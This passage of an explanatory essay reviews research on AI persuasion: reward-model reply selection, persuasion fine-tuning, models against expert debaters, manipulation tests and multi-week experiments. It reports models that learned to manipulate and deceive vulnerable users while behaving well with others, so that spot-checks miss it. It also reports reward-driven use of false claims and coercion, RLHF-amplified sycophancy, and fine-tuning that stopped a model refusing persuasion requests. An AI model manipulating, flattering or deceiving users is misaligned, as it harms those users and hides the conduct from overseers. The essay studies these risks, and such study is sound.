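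An uncertainty penalty has the same weakness. The program scores each tactic by its average success across several simulators, minus an amount that grows with their disagreement. Suppose three simulators give tactic A success rates of 90%, 70% and 50%, and tactic B 62%, 60% and 58%. A averages 70% and B averages 60%, but A's standard deviation is 20 points and B's is 2. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves A at 50% and B at 58%, so the program picks B. If all three simulators had wrongly put A at 70%, there would be no penalty and the program would pick A. Offline reinforcement learning uses similar caution about messages missing from its records, but none of the studies here tested an uncertainty penalty on people. Suh and colleagues mention simulators that track their own uncertainty only as an idea for future work.

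Making simulated listeners more stubborn might correct for their agreeableness, but it could also make the program trained on them more manipulative, whether or not the program persuades more people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes small models rewarded only for shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. Training made them use more false information, misrepresentation and coercion, especially when the listener was hard to persuade.

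### Are simulators catching up?

Simulators are getting better at sounding human. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a simulator by rewarding replies that a judge model can't tell from the real user's, and human judges also found its replies more lifelike. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that the judge has to keep learning too, because a simulator can exploit a fixed judge's flaws and become less natural. Better prompts alone may not be enough. In *AutoSim* (2026), a classifier could still easily tell simulated search users from real ones after every change to the prompt, and only retraining the model prevented this.

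However, a simulator can sound like a person without making decisions like one. It might learn to predict who will walk away if it is trained on records like Chen's, in which real people either paid or left. A company with a live product can also skip the simulator and learn from its own users which messages work.

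## What has made AI more persuasive to people, and does planning play a part?

In the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) learned which messages work from real conversations, without a simulated listener. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for one side, and rated their agreement again. The chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group chatted about something non-political, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' final ratings.

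With so many people, the researchers could measure several possible causes of persuasiveness separately.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 | 10.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | 8.6 |
| An instruction to argue with facts, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.3 | 8.3 |
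| Personal information about the listener | +0.4 | 8.5 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, Llama models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the best of several replies, models from OpenAI and xAI | +0.6 | 9.8 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same *post-training*, the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, but size made no clear difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, yet their persuasiveness differed by more than the 3.2 points the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

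Personal information about the listener helped surprisingly little. Some models were given the listener's initial view, the reasons for it, and details such as age and party, but no method of using this information added more than a point. A planner that tailors its arguments to a model of the listener, as the tuition-fee chatbot did, may therefore gain little in conversations like these.

### More facts, less accuracy

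Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models to eight persuasion strategies, and the instruction to argue with facts and evidence worked best. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the versions they tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

One of the less successful strategies, "deep canvassing", was a simple plan in which the model first asked about the listener's views and reflected them back, and brought in evidence only once it understood them. It persuaded people less than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Listening first uses up turns, and a fixed plan isn't the same as one that adapts to the listener, but the result still counts against the idea that listening first helps in a nine-minute conversation.

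The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the facts instruction, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points (average 9.4) and the models made 22 claims per conversation (average 5.6), of which 30% were inaccurate (average 16%).

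The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people. False claims matter more when most of the facts support the other side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise or lower belief, but they were far worse at promoting conspiracies when also told to use only accurate information. They were given only instructions, with no special training or search.

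### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The method that added 2.3 points to the Llama models is the closest any large experiment on people has come to game-playing AI. Hackenburg and colleagues first trained a *reward model*, which predicts how persuasive a reply will be. They took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment and cut each into partial conversations: the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They then trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how much the participant would be persuaded by the end of the full one. To keep the model from memorising the data, they also trained it to predict the participant's next reply, whether the latest message would earn a thumbs up, and how the participant would rate the conversation.

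In a live conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies to each message, or 20 in the final experiment. The reward model scored them, and the program sent the highest-scoring one. This method, called *best-of-k* selection, leaves the persuading model unchanged.

In AlphaGo's terms, the persuading model is a policy and the reward model is a value function, because it estimates the final result of a conversation before it ends. Choosing the top-scoring reply is then a search one move deep. This value function has an advantage over most of those in earlier sections because it was trained on data from tens of thousands of real people. It can also account for delayed effects, since a question that changes nobody's mind immediately can still score well if conversations with such questions tended to end in large changes.

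But the program never considers what it will say after the listener replies. Suppose stating a fact leads to a final shift of 8 points on average. Asking about the listener's worries leads to a shift of 10 points if the next message answers them and 5 if it doesn't, and the persuading model answers them only 20% of the time. In the training data, the question averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points, so the program states the fact. A program that looked two messages ahead would ask the question, answer the worries and get 10 points.

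The best-of-12 program could usually have found that answer too, since at least one of its 12 drafts would contain it 93% of the time. The program doesn't account for this, because its reward model was trained on conversations in which replies weren't chosen from several drafts. AlphaZero avoided this problem by repeatedly retraining its value function on games played with search, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model only on data from the first experiment.

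Picking the best draft also helps more when the drafts differ more. The researchers suggest that company models gained less because their drafts were more alike. If draft quality follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is about 1.6 standard deviations above average and the best of 20 about 1.9, so extra drafts soon add little. All the drafts also followed one assigned strategy, so the program couldn't switch if that strategy was failing.

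Even so, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The rest may have come from the reward model selecting replies with more relevant facts or better wording. This is good evidence that a learned value function can make a program more persuasive to people, but no version in the experiment looked further ahead.

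### Training on arguments that moved readers

Researchers can also use measured effects on people to retrain the persuader itself. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations. This added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with written texts.

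The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. They first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it to imitate arguments from an Anthropic dataset that records how much each argument changed readers' views. In the third stage, preference optimisation, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to train the model to favour the one that had changed readers' views more. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, helped them choose the training settings, but it only checked whether the output made sense.

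The researchers then randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after each one. All the texts except the neutral ones were tailored to the reader.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.056 |
| Model after the conspiracy stage | 0.103 |
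| After imitating persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Imitating persuasive arguments increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation, the only stage that used the measured effects, added 0.03. However, the margin of error includes a gain almost as large as the one from imitation, and both stages used the same arguments, so the study is weak evidence that training on outcomes doesn't help.

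The GPT-4 result is also hard to reconcile with the British experiments, where a single written message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. Dalmiere and colleagues' persuaders wrote one text and never saw a reply, so they had no later turns to plan.

### Prompted models against expert persuaders

By 2026, models with no special training in persuasion could beat experts at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included four world debating champions, and the debaters had time to research the issues and could win up to £1,000. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

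Claude also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants talked to Claude or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, and it had neither a search procedure nor a reward model.

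Speed and length explain much of the models' lead in the political conversations. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limits changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered most.

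The models, then, argued about as well as a coached debater at human speed. Planning might help most at that speed, because a persuader with room for 12 claims has to choose which ones to make, while one with room for 37 can include nearly everything.

The listener's attitude to machines may help too. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies thought an AI's opinions were fixed, so they presumably saw little point in arguing. This effect needs no skill from the persuader. It probably isn't the main reason that models beat the debaters, though, because participants in that comparison weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

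Other recent multi-turn experiments also used prompted models. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, GPT-5 usually had four turns and at most ten minutes, which left little time for a slow approach to work. OpenAI's o3 likewise had no added planner when it persuaded people in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*.

A prompted model may still do some planning, because reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem in private text before they answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises tests by Shanghai AI Laboratory on nine controversial topics, in which reasoning models were significantly more persuasive. But persuasiveness also rose with general ability, so the tests can't show that planning caused the difference.

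### Google's tests for manipulation

Developers have also relied on prompts in their own tests. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment. They told it either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive people or invent information. In the conversations about public policy, a language-model judge found at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3% of replies under the first instruction and 8.8% under the second.

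In those conversations, the version with extra manipulation changed minds about as often as the other version. In finance, it did better only at strengthening views that people already held, but in health it did better at reversing them.

Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of mind, and disparaging other groups with larger ones. The tactics may not have caused these differences, since the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. A system trained on outcomes could learn which tactics work and use them more. Google's test measured what Gemini does when told to manipulate, so it may understate what Gemini could learn to do.

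### Training on users' approval

Chatbot companies can also train models on whether users like the answers. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. This makes the problem easy to miss, because someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

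Later work suggests that targeting depends on what information the model has about users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces similar targeting in models trained for empathy, then contrasts it with training in which users' wish for validation is hidden from the model. Suppose 20% of users reward a model with +1 for telling them they were right in a quarrel, and the other 80% give it −0.1. If the model can distinguish the two groups, it flatters only the first. If it can't, flattery earns an average reward of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = +0.12, so it learns to flatter everyone. Flattering everyone is easier to detect but affects more people.

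A modest reward for agreement can make a model agree much more often. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's choices between answers. *Sycophancy* here means endorsing a user's false belief because the user has expressed it. When a KL penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference version, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by *e*^(*g*/β), where *g* is the extra reward for agreeing and β is the strength of the penalty. For a model that agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before training, if *g* is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 1.85, which means it agrees 65% of the time.

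OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models too flattering, which *Position* (2026) cites as a sign of what training for short-term approval can do. Flattery doesn't require planning, since agreement usually pleases a user at once. It also differs from the persuasion in the political experiments because it confirms what people already think instead of trying to change it.

### What would happen over several weeks?

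The experiments on people leave open how much planning adds to persuasion. It may add little if persuasion depends mostly on information and fluency, or it may matter a great deal over longer periods, which researchers have hardly tested.

For a single conversation, the first explanation has more support. Adding facts helped, while listening first and tailoring arguments to the person did little or no good. The reward model is a partial exception because it increased persuasion by more than the extra facts seem to explain, but it looked only one message ahead.

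The explanations differ most on the effects of repeated contact. If AI persuades mainly through information, each conversation should have a small effect that then fades. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If a monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the total survived until the next one, the shift after each conversation would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. In practice it would probably level off lower, because the persuader would run out of new facts. Under this explanation, a planner would do no better than an ordinary chatbot that presented the same facts equally often.

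The effects fade sharply over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their 2026 study after five to ten months, the models' effect on political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate check about four and a half months after the charity conversations, they no longer detected any effect on donations.

If long-term planning matters, a planner's advantage should instead grow with each contact. It could spend the first week learning what someone cares about, then earn their trust and make its request much later. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes how this could become manipulation. Agreeable replies encourage a user to return and share sensitive details, which the system then uses to steer the user towards a hidden goal. The paper presents this as a possibility to test, since existing studies don't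 establish the whole sequence.

So far, repetition alone seems to persuade people only weakly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and it shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

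Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. Both arguments give reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots are already changing many minds, but they are less relevant to planning. Kalla's chatbot waited for the subject to arise before arguing, whereas a system that planned across the whole eight weeks might have created opportunities to argue.

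A direct test would give two groups the same model, number of messages and facts for eight weeks. The program would choose each message for its predicted effect that day in one group, and for its predicted effect at the end of week eight in the other. The second group should be persuaded more if long-term planning matters, while the two should end up about equal if information is what matters. Choosing messages for their effect at week eight would require a value function trained on thousands of eight-week histories, which chatbot companies are more likely to have than academic researchers.
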